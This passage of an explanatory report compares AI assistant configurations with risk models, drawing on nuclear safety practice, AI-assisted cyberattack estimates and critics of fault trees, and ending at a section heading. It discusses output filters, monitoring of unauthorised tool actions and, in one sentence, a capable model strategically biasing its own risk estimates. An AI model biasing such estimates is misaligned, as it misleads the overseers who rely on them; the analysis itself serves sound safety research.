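A paired comparison is better than running this simulation separately for A and B and comparing the results. In each draw, the computer samples each shared input once and uses that value for both configurations. It samples the remaining inputs separately for each configuration, calculates both risks, and records which is lower. The share of draws in which B has the lower risk is the probability that B is safer, according to the experts' estimates and the model.

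Here are two invented draws:

| Input | Draw 1 | Draw 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious user makes an attempt (per year) | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| The output filter fails | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Outside defences fail | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| The model's help is decisive: A | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| The model's help is decisive: B | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Catastrophic unauthorised action: A (per year) | 0.00002 | 0.0003 |
| Catastrophic unauthorised action: B (per year) | 0.000002 | 0.00004 |
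| **Total risk: A** | 0.000024 | 0.0027 |
| **Total risk: B** | 0.0000035 | 0.00084 |

B's risk is about a seventh of A's in the first draw and about a third of A's in the second. But B's risk in the second draw is 35 times A's risk in the first. Simulating A and B separately would allow that comparison, which makes no sense because the company would be judging A in a world with few malicious users and a good filter, and B in a world with many malicious users and a poor filter. The true number of malicious users, though unknown, is the same for both configurations when the company chooses between them.

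In this model, A gives the same explanations as B, and its tools can only add to the help it gives. B's risk is therefore higher only in draws where unauthorised action is more likely with B than with A, by enough to outweigh any extra risk from A's help. This could happen if, for example, the company's monitoring misses code that users run by hand.

### A formula for the probability that B is safer

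If each risk follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows the bell-shaped normal curve, a formula gives the result. The lognormal distribution is a fair approximation for a risk that is the product of several uncertain factors, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards the normal curve.

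Let $k$ be A's median risk divided by B's, $s$ the standard deviation of each risk's logarithm (the same for both), and $r$ the correlation between the two logarithms. If $r$ is 0, we learn nothing about B's risk from finding that A's is higher than expected. If $r$ is 1, the two risks rise and fall together exactly.

B is safer when $\ln R_A - \ln R_B$ is above zero. That difference is also normal, with mean $\ln k$ and variance

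$$s^2 + s^2 - 2rs^2 = 2s^2(1 - r)$$

The probability that it is above zero is therefore

$$P(\text{B safer}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln k}{s\sqrt{2(1-r)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $z$.

The medians for A and B are the earlier totals of 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 25,000, so $k = 5$. If the 90% interval for each risk spans a factor of 1,000, then $s = \ln 1000 / 3.29$, or about 2.1, because a 90% interval covers 3.29 standard deviations. With no correlation, the formula gives $\Phi(0.54)$, or a 71% probability that B is safer. The second row of the table shows how this probability changes with $r$, and the other rows show the effect of a different ratio or a narrower interval.

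| Ratio of medians, $k$ | Factor spanned by each 90% interval | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 59% | 63% | 77% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 71% | 78% | 96% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 78% | 86% | 99% |
| 5 | 100 | 79% | 87% | 99% |

With a ratio of five, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 helps more than making each estimate ten times more precise. Raising the correlation may also be easier, since careful pairing can do it without new evidence, but only if the configurations share the inputs.

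A correlation of 0.9 is easier to interpret if each risk's uncertainty is split into a shared part and a part specific to that configuration. The correlation is then the shared part's fraction of the variance. At $r = 0.9$, the part specific to B has a 90% interval spanning a factor of about 9. At $r = 0.5$, the factor is about 130. A company that wants to rely on the 96% figure should therefore check whether it knows the effects specific to B, such as what happens when users run its code by hand, to within a factor of about 9.

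If the two risks have different spreads, $s_A$ and $s_B$, the formula's denominator becomes $\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2r s_A s_B}$, and even perfect correlation no longer makes the order certain. The spreads are likely to differ when A is compared with D, the separately trained model, because the company may know much more or much less about D than about A.

The formula is also unsuitable for comparing A with C. In the tree, the probability of C's misuse path is that of A's path multiplied by the chance that the second filter fails when the first one has. That chance can't exceed 1, so C can never have the higher risk in a paired simulation, as the company already knew from the diagram. The count would be 100% even if the second filter were almost useless. The company would learn more from the distribution of the ratio between the two risks, which shows how much the second filter is likely to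 reduce the risk.

### Why two separate intervals are not enough

In the example, A's 90% interval runs from about 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 160, and B's from about 1 in 790,000 to 1 in 790. These intervals alone don't determine the chance that B is safer, because each describes the company's uncertainty about one risk, not how the two risks move together. The intervals are the same whether the correlation is 0, which gives a 71% chance that B is safer, or 0.9, which gives a 96% chance. On a chart they would overlap for most of their length, and many readers would mistakenly conclude that the evidence can't distinguish the two configurations.

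The analyst must therefore record which uncertainties the systems share, in addition to following Kaplan and Garrick's advice to state the uncertainty in full for both systems before comparing them. Leaving out this record does no harm if the intervals are far enough apart. With medians a thousand times apart and the same spread, B has a 99% chance of being safer even without any correlation.

The difference between A's and B's average risk is the same whether the simulations are paired or separate, so a company that only wants the lowest average risk would choose B in every row of the table. But pairing does change the estimated chance that this choice is a mistake.

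### An uncertain rate that appears twice

A similar rule applies inside a single configuration. Suppose C's two filters are of the same type, and the company knows only the earlier estimate of the miss rate for either, which gives a 90% chance that it is 1 in 200 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 20. The average miss rate is 0.0095. Squaring it gives 0.00009, or about 1 in 11,000, as the chance that both filters miss the same dangerous answer.

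This is too low. There is one unknown rate, and it applies to both filters. If it is 1 in 200, both miss with probability 0.000025, and if it is 1 in 20, with probability 0.0025. The weighted average is 0.00027, or about 1 in 3,700, three times the first figure. In general, for an uncertain probability $p$,

$$E[p^2] = (E[p])^2 + \text{Var}(p)$$

so squaring the average leaves out the variance. In a simulation the remedy is to draw the rate once and use it for both filters. Apostolakis and Kaplan pointed out the mistake in 1981, and nuclear analysts now call the effect the state-of-knowledge correlation.

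The state-of-knowledge correlation can exist even if the filters miss dangerous answers independently of each other, because it arises only from the company being wrong about both filters at once. If the filters also share a blind spot, they are subject to common-cause failure, and the chance that both fail is higher still. According to EPRI, a research institute of the electric power industry, common-cause failure usually adds more to a plant's estimated risk than the state-of-knowledge correlation does.

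The standard example, from EPRI's guidance for nuclear plants, is a set of similar pumps. Their failure rates usually come from the same records, so each Monte Carlo trial should draw one rate and use it for every such pump. Otherwise the analyst will underestimate both the average risk and its spread.

The error grows with the width of the distribution. For a lognormal rate that appears twice in an AND gate, the correct average is $e^{s^2}$ times the naive one, or about seven times if the rate's 90% interval spans a factor of 100. EPRI calculates that, with an interval this wide, the correction to the total stays below 10% only if combinations with such a repeated rate contribute less than about 2% of the risk. In the earlier figures for C, the path through both filters contributed between a sixth and two fifths of the risk.

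In several nuclear risk models that EPRI surveyed, the correction raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10%. But EPRI warns that the effect can be much greater when the analyst is estimating how modifying a plant changes its risk, because that change may depend mainly on the combinations in which the rate is repeated. Adding a second filter to A is this kind of modification. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, tells plant operators to include the effect in their calculations or justify treating it as negligible.

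### What more draws can and cannot do

A simulation's result varies a little from one run to the next because the draws are random. If the true share of draws in which B is safer is $p$, the standard error after $N$ draws is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For a share of 71%, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points after 100 draws, 0.45 after 10,000 and 0.045 after a million.

However, if the analyst sampled A and B independently when their correlation was really 0.9, the million draws would give a very precise 70.6% when the right answer was 96%. The computer can only draw from the distributions the analyst gave it. If the experts' ranges are too narrow, more draws only reproduce those ranges more accurately.

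The NRC's guidance distinguishes between uncertainty about a model's inputs, its form, and what it leaves out. For the assistant, the filter's failure rate is an input, whether two filters fail independently is a question of form, and a route to catastrophe that nobody has included in the model is an omission. An ordinary Monte Carlo simulation covers uncertainty about the inputs. An analyst can also include a question of form as another uncertain input, for example by assigning a 50% chance that the filters fail independently, but has to think of the question first.

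Murray and colleagues expect that one such addition, the probability that testers failed to bring out everything an AI model can do, would affect their results more than any other input.

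## The view that rankings hold even when the absolute figures do not

If testers fail to bring out everything the base model can do, the company's risk figures for A, B and C will all be too low. Some analysts would still trust the comparison, because the same mistake affects all three. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) take this position on their own results in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They advise against basing decisions directly on the numbers without further validation, but think the numbers can be useful for "relative and directional analysis such as risk prioritization".

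The argument is easy to state in symbols. Write the estimate for configuration $i$ as

$$\hat R_i = c\,e_i R_i$$

where $R_i$ is the true risk, $c$ is an error common to all the configurations, and $e_i$ is an error in that configuration's figure alone. Dividing A's estimate by B's removes $c$:

$$\frac{\hat R_A}{\hat R_B} = \frac{e_A}{e_B}\cdot\frac{R_A}{R_B}$$

In the fault tree, A's estimated risk was five times B's, so B is actually safer as long as $e_A/e_B$ is below five, even if $c$ makes both figures a thousand times too low. When more of the uncertainty lies in $c$, the two risks are more strongly correlated and their order is more certain. A mistake that adds the same amount to both risks changes their ratio but not their order.

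The ranking may also be all the company needs when A and B are equally useful and cost the same. In that case, learning that both are ten times as dangerous as expected gives it no reason to switch from B to A.

People who hold this view also value numbers because they help specialists find where they disagree. Two specialists who both call A's risk "significant" may still disagree about how large it is. If one thinks the filter fails 10% of the time and the other thinks 40%, they know to test the failure rate. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues add that numerical forecasts are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay flat, its builders have to explain the difference. However, specialists can agree on every step and still disagree on the total because they would combine the steps differently, and the model's builders have already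 chosen one way to combine them.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The view has a precedent in nuclear safety. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one every 200 years on average in a country with 100 reactors. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Muntzing, the government's director of regulation, agreed that the risk was very low and smaller than most others people face. That comparison depends on a sound absolute figure, because the errors in a reactor study have no counterpart in, say, the statistics on road deaths.

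In 1977 the NRC set up a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reported in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that they could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure that its error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated", but could not say by how much.

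The group had found mistakes in both directions. The study made the risk look larger by giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident and by often using the cautious assumptions that regulators prefer. It also treated common-cause failure inadequately and may have left out some accidents, which made the risk look smaller. The group could not weigh these mistakes against each other. In *Nuclear Reactors*, on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis told the interviewer it was "exactly right" that the findings might be correct without anyone being able to measure whether they were.

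Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than 4 times too low. But it also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13. In January 1979 the NRC said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable, in a statement quoted by WISE International, an anti-nuclear group.

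Lewis and colleagues nevertheless judged the method sound. They advised the NRC generally not to use it to estimate the absolute risk of subsystems without adequate data and a way to quantify the uncertainty. Where data were poor, it could still provide bounds on the risk or show which sequences of failures lead to an accident. They wanted fault trees and event trees to be among the main tools for evaluating new designs and reviewing safety rules. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that core melts were much rarer than experience alone had shown.

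The group also thought that the NRC had neglected the study's findings on the relative importance of different accidents. The study had identified transients (disturbances of normal operation), small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, but the NRC's research and regulation gave them too little weight. Six months later, at Three Mile Island, a loss of feedwater led to a leak through a stuck valve, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. By then the NRC no longer trusted the study's overall figure, but the accident involved all three of the contributors the study had identified.

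This is the best historical evidence for the view, but it comes from a single accident. Lewis and colleagues also rejected some of the study's conclusions about relative importance. They were unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added only negligibly to the risk. The review therefore supports trusting a ranking of accidents that the analysts studied well, but gives less reason to trust one that includes accidents they dismissed.

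### How the US regulator judges a change to a plant

The NRC now routinely uses risk models to compare a plant before and after a change. An operator might ask to test a pump less often or keep a backup generator out of service for longer. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide 1.174* (1998) describes how to support such a request with a risk model. The current version, *RG 1.174, Rev. 3* (January 2018), discusses uncertainty at greater length.

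The operator calculates the core-damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor core, with and without the change. The NRC's response depends on the difference:

| Calculated change in core-damage frequency, per year | The NRC's usual response |
|---|---|
| A decrease | It treats the condition on core-damage frequency as met |
| An increase below 1 in 1,000,000 | It considers the request, even without a calculated total |
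| An increase from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | It considers the request only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| An increase above 1 in 100,000 | It does not normally consider the request |

The limits are meant to be approximate, and the NRC also considers other factors, such as whether the plant still has several independent layers of protection. The operator does not need to calculate the total for very small increases, but if there were signs that the total was well above 1 in 10,000, attention would shift to reducing it.

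The guide is often cited as a success for relative risk, but only the first row relies on order alone. The other rows depend on the size of the difference, which a shared error can distort. Suppose an operator calculates that a request would raise the frequency by 5 in 10 million a year, but every frequency in its model is ten times too low. The true increase is then 5 in a million a year, which puts the request in the third row, where the total matters as well.

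Subtracting one estimate from another removes some errors. If the model omits fires that would damage the core once in 50,000 years with or without the change, the calculated increase is still correct, but the total is too low, and the third row depends on the total. So the NRC relies less on comparison and more on the absolute level as the increase grows. A company following the same practice could accept a safeguard that clearly reduces risk even if it didn't know the total risk, but it would need absolute estimates before giving A more tools.

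### When risk models of AI agree on the order

In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues apply a similar argument to AI. They expect the field to need several risk models built on different assumptions. Two models might produce very different figures for yearly damage but the same ranking of interventions by how much good they do. They write that "ordinal agreement is a positive signal even when cardinal estimates diverge" (ordinal refers to the order, cardinal to the sizes). They think such agreement may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy.

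Suppose one team estimates yearly deaths from configurations A, B and C at 10, 2 and 7, and another estimates 0.1, 0.03 and 0.08. The estimates differ by a factor of up to 100, but both teams would choose B. If the teams had ranked B and C differently, the company would know to look for the assumption behind the difference. Jackson and colleagues consider such a disagreement informative in itself.

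They also argue that the evidence needed depends on its use. Many current models cover only some of the ways harm could occur, so they may in effect give lower bounds on the risk. A regulator checking whether a system is below a risk threshold needs an upper bound. Someone choosing between interventions may need only a lower bound, or just the direction of each intervention's effect.

The step from lower bounds to a ranking needs more support, because two lower bounds do not by themselves show which risk is higher. If configuration A's risk is at least 1 in 5,000 and B's is at least 1 in 25,000, B's could still be higher. The ranking follows only if the risk the model leaves out is similar for both, or small compared with the gap between the bounds.

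### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues offer the most developed numerical example for AI. They used the six-step method to model nine kinds of cyberattack, by attackers ranging from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each kind, they estimated yearly economic damage in three cases: attackers without useful AI, attackers with the best AI of late 2025, and attackers with an AI that can solve every task in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to find.

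| Attack | Attacker | Estimated risk with late-2025 AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Hobbyist | Higher (the largest increase) |
| Data theft with bought passwords | Low-skilled | Higher |
| Stealing passwords to sell | Low-skilled | Higher |
| Flooding a website with traffic | Criminal group | Higher |
| Ransomware, small company | Criminal group | Higher |
| Ransomware, large company | Criminal group | Lower |
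| Sabotage, small infrastructure | Highly capable | Higher |
| Sabotage, large infrastructure | Highly capable | Higher |
| Espionage | Top state agency | Lower |

Estimated risk rose much further with an AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks. No single factor explained the increases. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attackers, while in others it mainly made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. AI also did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

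Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, but only for ransomware against small companies. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulating five experts, estimated the other scenarios and repeated the humans' scenario as a check. On that scenario, both groups found that AI raises the risk, but the humans' figure for the increase was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' figure. The two groups' probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower.

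This is a case of agreement on order but not on size, though an easy one, since few people would expect capable AI to make ransomware attacks less damaging. The simulated experts did worse on finer distinctions. They sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could solve a harder task, although their instructions said it could solve all the easier ones too. The humans' estimates rose steadily with difficulty. The simulated experts might therefore rank A and B in the wrong order if A scores only slightly higher on a benchmark.

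The two decreases in the table also deserve suspicion. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which explains part of the decreases. The other part is statistical, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which cut off the long tail of very large losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that the most likely yearly loss without AI is $1 million but rare disasters bring the average to $3 million. If an estimator raises the most likely loss to $1.2 million and gives a symmetrical range around it, the average becomes $1.2 million. The estimated risk has then fallen by 60%, although the most likely loss has risen by 20%.

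Comparisons between different kinds of attack are weaker still. Phishing had the largest increase with late-2025 AI, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. Murray and colleagues also examined whether AI lets attackers move on to larger targets, and found no clear sign of this for ransomware. For infrastructure, AI increased the number of attackers more at large facilities than at small ones, but it increased successful attacks more at small facilities.

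The models do not compare safeguards, because Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities. They suggest multiplying the risk estimate by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. The argument for rankings is most convincing with this addition, because the disputed numbers about attackers and damage cancel when two configurations are compared. With the filter figures from the Bayesian network (0.13 for C and 0.2 for A), C's misuse risk is 65% of A's, whether the remaining factors imply ten deaths or ten thousand.

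### Shared errors and repeated mistakes

An error cancels only if it has the same effect on each configuration, which a common source does not guarantee. For example, the simulated experts' tendency to narrow their ranges came from one language model, but it distorted the results most where the baseline had a long tail, and may have helped turn an increase into a decrease.

The same could happen with the assistant. Suppose testers missed the base model's skill at writing harmful code. Although A and B share this skill, missing it adds more to B's risk than to A's if the company monitors what A runs but cannot see what B's users run by hand. Part of the error then belongs in $e_B$ rather than $c$. The company has even less reason to assume that errors about A and D will cancel, because D has a different base model.

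Agreement between models is convincing only if they could have gone wrong separately. Suppose that two orders are equally likely beforehand and that each of two models has a 70% chance of finding the right one. If their mistakes are independent and they agree, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 84\%$$

A third independent model that agrees would raise the chance that the ranking is correct to 93%. If all three models rest on the same assumption and are wrong whenever that assumption is wrong, the chance stays at 70%.

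Many models could wrongly assume that their inputs are independent, a mistake that Jackson and colleagues themselves point out. Suppose the company can either add the second filter to A or improve A's monitoring, which would halve the risk of unauthorised action and bring the total to 0.00015. Two teams build separate models, and both treat the filters as independent. Both calculate a total of 0.00012 with the second filter, so they recommend it. Including the filters' shared blind spot raises that total to 0.000165, so monitoring was the better choice and both teams ranked the two options wrongly.

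## The view that the uncertainty is too wide for a ranking to be trusted

Errors that the configurations share may cancel in a comparison, but a ranking also needs a limit on the errors they do not share. Critics doubt that anyone can establish such a limit for AI. They argue that analysts cannot list the ways AI might fail, have no past catastrophes to learn from, and make modeling choices that may alone determine the order, so the ranking looks more certain than it is.

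### Failures that nobody can list in advance

A fault tree contains only the failures that an analyst has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) contrast AI with medicine, where regulators may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to detect it. With the most advanced AI, analysts cannot list the possible catastrophes, so probabilities lose much of their meaning. Analysts also tend to infer future risks only from past experience, which Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem.

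In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Heidy Khlaaf (2023) objects to fault trees in particular. Engineers developed them for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software fails systematically, meaning that a design fault causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. Engineers also cannot find an AI model's faults by studying its design, because the design determines how the model learns but not what it learns.

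A systematic failure can still have a rate. If A's filter always misses dangerous answers written in a certain style, and 1 in 200 test answers has that style, the miss rate in the test is 1 in 200. But malicious users choose what they ask for, so once they learn about the style they will all use it, and the filter will fail every time. A's total risk would then rise to 0.0006 a year and B's to 0.00016. B would still be safer, so in this case Khlaaf's objection weakens the absolute figures more than the ranking. The ranking could change in a comparison with D, whose safeguards may have different weak points.

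In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), Nancy Leveson argues that accidents can also happen when every part works as intended. Suppose a user asks the assistant ten questions, and the filter correctly passes each answer because each is harmless alone, but together the answers describe a dangerous procedure. No component has failed, so a tree that contains only the event "the output filter fails" omits this accident. Leveson therefore bases her accident model, STAMP, on interactions within the whole system rather than on chains of failures.

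Leveson tested a related method of hazard analysis, STPA, on the Black Hawk helicopter. The official assessment had rated a loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, relying on duplicate hardware and rigorous software development. She points out that duplicates protect against wear but not against a design error that both copies contain. The STPA analysis found realistic ways for every failure dismissed as improbable to occur. In a second project, a naval vessel entered service based on its official assessment and collided with a nuclear submarine within two months. The accident resembled a scenario that the STPA analysis had identified and the officials had ignored.

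Leveson calls this evidence anecdotal, and it comes from two projects on which she and her colleagues tried out their own method. She also describes the neglected Black Hawk scenarios as "relatively likely", which is in some tension with her view that nobody can predict likelihood with any accuracy.

### No catastrophes to check the models against

Analysts can compare a flood risk model with flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk models have no such record, because the catastrophes they are meant to anticipate have not happened. Nobody can validate a model without outcomes to compare it with, but waiting for those outcomes would defeat the model's purpose.

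Even a large amount of experience would be weak evidence about whether A or B is safer. Suppose 1,000 companies each used the assistant for five years, and the figures in the fault tree were correct. The chance of seeing no catastrophe would be about 37% with A and 82% with B, so a record without one would be unsurprising with either configuration.

Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk model instead. In an uplift study, for example, researchers measure how much better novice hackers perform when they have unrestricted access to an AI model. The company could use such a study to check its figures for how often the assistant's help is decisive, but it would learn nothing about unauthorised actions, which account for more than half of B's advantage over A.

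The problem is older than AI. Some safety researchers believe that quantitative assessment probably helps people design safer systems, but admit that they cannot show it. They still consider estimates of a risk's absolute size a necessary part of good safety regulation.

### When the analyst's choices decide the order

Many organisations rank risks with a matrix of severity and likelihood categories. Leveson warns that the order can depend on how someone drew the matrix. Suppose an analyst scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 4 and multiplies the two scores. A gets 3 for severity and 3 for likelihood, while D, whose accidents would be rarer but worse, gets 4 and 2. A then scores 9 and D scores 8. If the analyst instead makes each severity category count twice as much as the one below (1, 2, 4 and 8), A scores 12 and D scores 16, so the order reverses without any new information about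 either configuration.

A fault tree with a single top event avoids this problem because it uses probabilities rather than scores, but the analyst still chooses which scenarios to include, how finely to divide them and which events to treat as independent. Jackson and colleagues warn that when data are scarce, a model's conclusions may change significantly as its inputs vary within plausible limits. They do not show how often such changes reverse a ranking of configurations.

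### Guesses that look like measurements

Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues doubted that the available data justify very detailed models, which may give "a false sense of accuracy". If a specialist cannot say how likely an attack is to succeed, dividing the attack into twenty steps may only produce twenty guesses. The participants saw more promise in combining several weak sources of evidence to reach at least an order-of-magnitude estimate.

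Language models that simulate experts can add to the false sense of accuracy because they produce complete sets of figures on demand. Jackson and colleagues consider it circular to use AI models to estimate the risks of AI models. A more capable model might also bias its answers strategically.

A ranking can be more misleading than the figures behind it, because a list such as "B, C, A" leaves out the uncertainty. A statement such as "B is 96% likely to be safer than A" also leaves out the correlation assumed in calculating it, so a manager who sees only the 96% has no reason to ask about that assumption.

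Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe a similar danger in military procurement. They argue that AI companies have borrowed terms such as "safety case" from safety engineering without the rigour they imply, so officials may approve systems with only "a veneer of safety". They criticise terminology and weak evaluations rather than rankings, but a risk model could mislead officials in the same way.

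### What the critics actually reject

None of these critics rejects every ranking. Khlaaf comes close to rejecting the numbers, since she calls estimating failure probabilities for AI an open problem. But she keeps a hazard risk index, which combines severity and likelihood categories, to show how hazards compare and which to control first. She would also recalculate the index after each safety measure, which amounts to comparing two configurations. She leaves open how to obtain the likelihood that the index requires.

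Khlaaf does not object to absolute figures in principle either. She and Myers West criticise AI companies' safety frameworks for lacking quantitative thresholds, and give safety integrity levels as an example of what is missing. A level 1 safeguard fails on between 1% and 10% of the occasions when it is needed, and a level 4 safeguard on between 0.001% and 0.01%. A's filter fails in 20% of malicious projects, so it would not reach level 1. If each answer is counted separately, the filter misses 1 in 200, which would put it at level 2. The company would have to decide what counts as an occasion before it could apply such a threshold.

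Khlaaf also insists on a defined setting of use. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. By her argument, a company could assess A to D as assistants for laboratory scientists but not sensibly ask which of the underlying models is safest for every purpose.

Leveson goes further than Khlaaf, because she thinks likelihood is impossible to predict with any accuracy. That undermines rankings based on probabilities as well as the absolute figures. But she would still rank hazards by the severity of the losses they could cause and the strength of the possible controls.

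Carpenter and colleagues want more estimates. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios of catastrophes that have not happened, and that insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. Repeating the process would identify more events that no one had imagined, though it could never show that the list was complete. Jackson and colleagues see value in agreement on a ranking.

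### Removing hazards and setting fixed limits

Critics would rather make a system safer by design than calculate how safe it is. According to the Surfing Complexity blog post *All we can do is find problems* (2020), Leveson argued in a talk that hazard analysis can find problems but cannot prove that none exist. She wanted engineers to use it early to generate safety requirements for the design.

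The surest remedy is to remove the hazard. The US military's safety standard, which Khlaaf and Myers West cite, calls for eliminating hazards where possible and minimising the risk from those that remain. Chemical engineers eliminate a hazard when they replace a toxic material with a harmless one. Taking away the assistant's tools is similar, whereas a second filter adds a barrier but leaves the hazard in place. Someone who followed this standard would try B before C.

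If the company can't remove the hazard, it can set a deterministic limit, a condition that the system must meet however unlikely a violation seems. It could require that the assistant never be able to order biological materials without a person's approval, and enforce this in software outside the model. It could also require that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe. C would break this second rule, as A does, because in the fault tree an unauthorised action alone can cause a catastrophe. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) likewise proposes non-probabilistic strategies for systems built on large language models.

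### Comparing the pathways that stay open

The company can also compare configurations by listing which pathways to catastrophe each leaves open. This table divides the fault tree's two causes a little further:

| Pathway | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious user gets a decisive explanation | Open | Open | Open if both filters fail |
| A malicious user gets decisive help from the tools | Open | Closed | Open if both filters fail |
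| The assistant takes a catastrophic action with its tools | Open | Closed | Open |
| Someone runs catastrophic code from the assistant by hand | Open | Open | Open |

Call these pathways $E$ (explanation), $T$ (tools), $U$ (unauthorised action) and $H$ (by hand). If removing the tools changes nothing else, every chain of events that ends in catastrophe with B would also do so with A. Therefore

$$R_B = P(E \cup H) \le P(E \cup H \cup T \cup U) = R_A$$

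whatever the probabilities are and whether or not the events are independent. The argument also covers pathways that nobody has listed, as long as removing the tools does not open new ones or make existing ones more likely. That makes it a better answer to the objection about unknown failures than any estimate of their probability.

But the condition that nothing else changes is an assumption about behaviour. Without tools, scientists may run much more code by hand, where the company cannot monitor it. The fourth pathway would then be more likely with B than with A, and the inequality would no longer follow. The inequality also doesn't show how much safer B is. If the tools were almost harmless, the company might have given up a useful feature for a very small reduction in risk.

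A similar argument places C at or below A, since C has the same pathways with an extra barrier across two of them. The argument cannot rank B against C, because B closes two pathways completely, while only C makes it harder to get a dangerous explanation. With the fault tree's figures and the filters' shared blind spot, B's risk is 0.00004 and C's is 0.000165. If instead the filters fail independently and the risk from unauthorised action is only 0.00001 for both configurations, B's risk is still 0.00004 but C's falls to 0.00003. The order reverses even though the table of pathways is the same in both cases. The table is even less help with D, which has a different base model and may have pathways of its own.

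### Whether a choice without numbers avoids estimates

Supporters of risk models reply that a company choosing between B and C has to estimate their risks whether or not it writes the estimates down. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support decisions about trade-offs.

The hidden estimate can be written out. Let $m$ be A's yearly risk from misuse, and $f$ the chance that C's second filter fails when the first has failed. Let $u_B$ and $u_C$ be the risks from unauthorised action. In the fault tree, removing the tools reduces the risk from misuse to 30% of $m$, so B is safer than C when

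$$0.3m + u_B < fm + u_C$$

A company that chooses B because "removing a hazard is better than adding a filter" is relying on this inequality being true, even if nobody there has considered it.

Leveson agrees that people estimate risk badly when they do it informally. They may judge an event unlikely, for example, because they can't easily think of a cause. She recommends searching systematically for causes, then judging how strong the available controls are. She compares analysts who concentrate on component failures, for which records exist, to a man who looks for his wallet under a streetlight because the light is better there. Her argument suggests that asking for a number can draw attention away from the dangers that matter.

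Judging the strength of a control still requires an estimate, since calling C's second filter weak means that $f$ is high. The supporters are therefore right that ranking B and C requires some judgement of size. But the critics also have a point, because that judgement can be much less demanding than a full set of probabilities. If $f$ is above 0.3 and B has no more risk from unauthorised action than C, B is safer however many malicious users there are. The company could test whether the second filter catches more than 70% of what the first one misses, though the 0.3 threshold is itself an estimate that needs support.

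### Combining guarantees with probabilities

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for the wider range of risks. They recommend the same combination for advanced AI. Their comparison shows that the combination is common practice, but it doesn't measure how much the combination contributes to those industries' safety.

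The company could first reject any configuration of the assistant that could order biological materials without approval, however low the estimated probability. It could then use a risk model to compare the remaining configurations, including pairs such as B and D that a list of pathways cannot rank.

In one version of the proposal, developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with thresholds set in advance. Touzet and colleagues leave the level of acceptable risk to policymakers. Khlaaf and Myers West also want democratic institutions, rather than AI companies, to decide it. The two groups therefore agree more about who should set the limits than about how well anyone can currently calculate the risks.

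The main obstacle to hard guarantees is that engineers must understand what they are guaranteeing. A company can block the assistant's access to a supplier with ordinary software and inspect that software for faults. It cannot yet guarantee that the base model will never explain a dangerous procedure, because nobody knows in enough detail how the model produces its answers. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems with provable safety properties. Until such systems exist, guarantees can cover much of what the assistant does with its tools, but the company must still estimate the risk from its explanations, which is present in A, B and C.

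## The view that configurations should be ranked only where the order holds under every plausible assumption

A company that cannot guarantee what its assistant will explain has to estimate the risk, but it does not have to settle on one estimate. It can calculate the risks of A to D under every set of assumptions that the evidence fails to rule out. It then ranks B as safer than A only if B has the lower risk under every set, and leaves the pair unranked if the order changes. People who hold this middle position agree with the critics that nobody knows the right model, but they think that some comparisons give the same result in every plausible model.

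### Six levels of treating uncertainty

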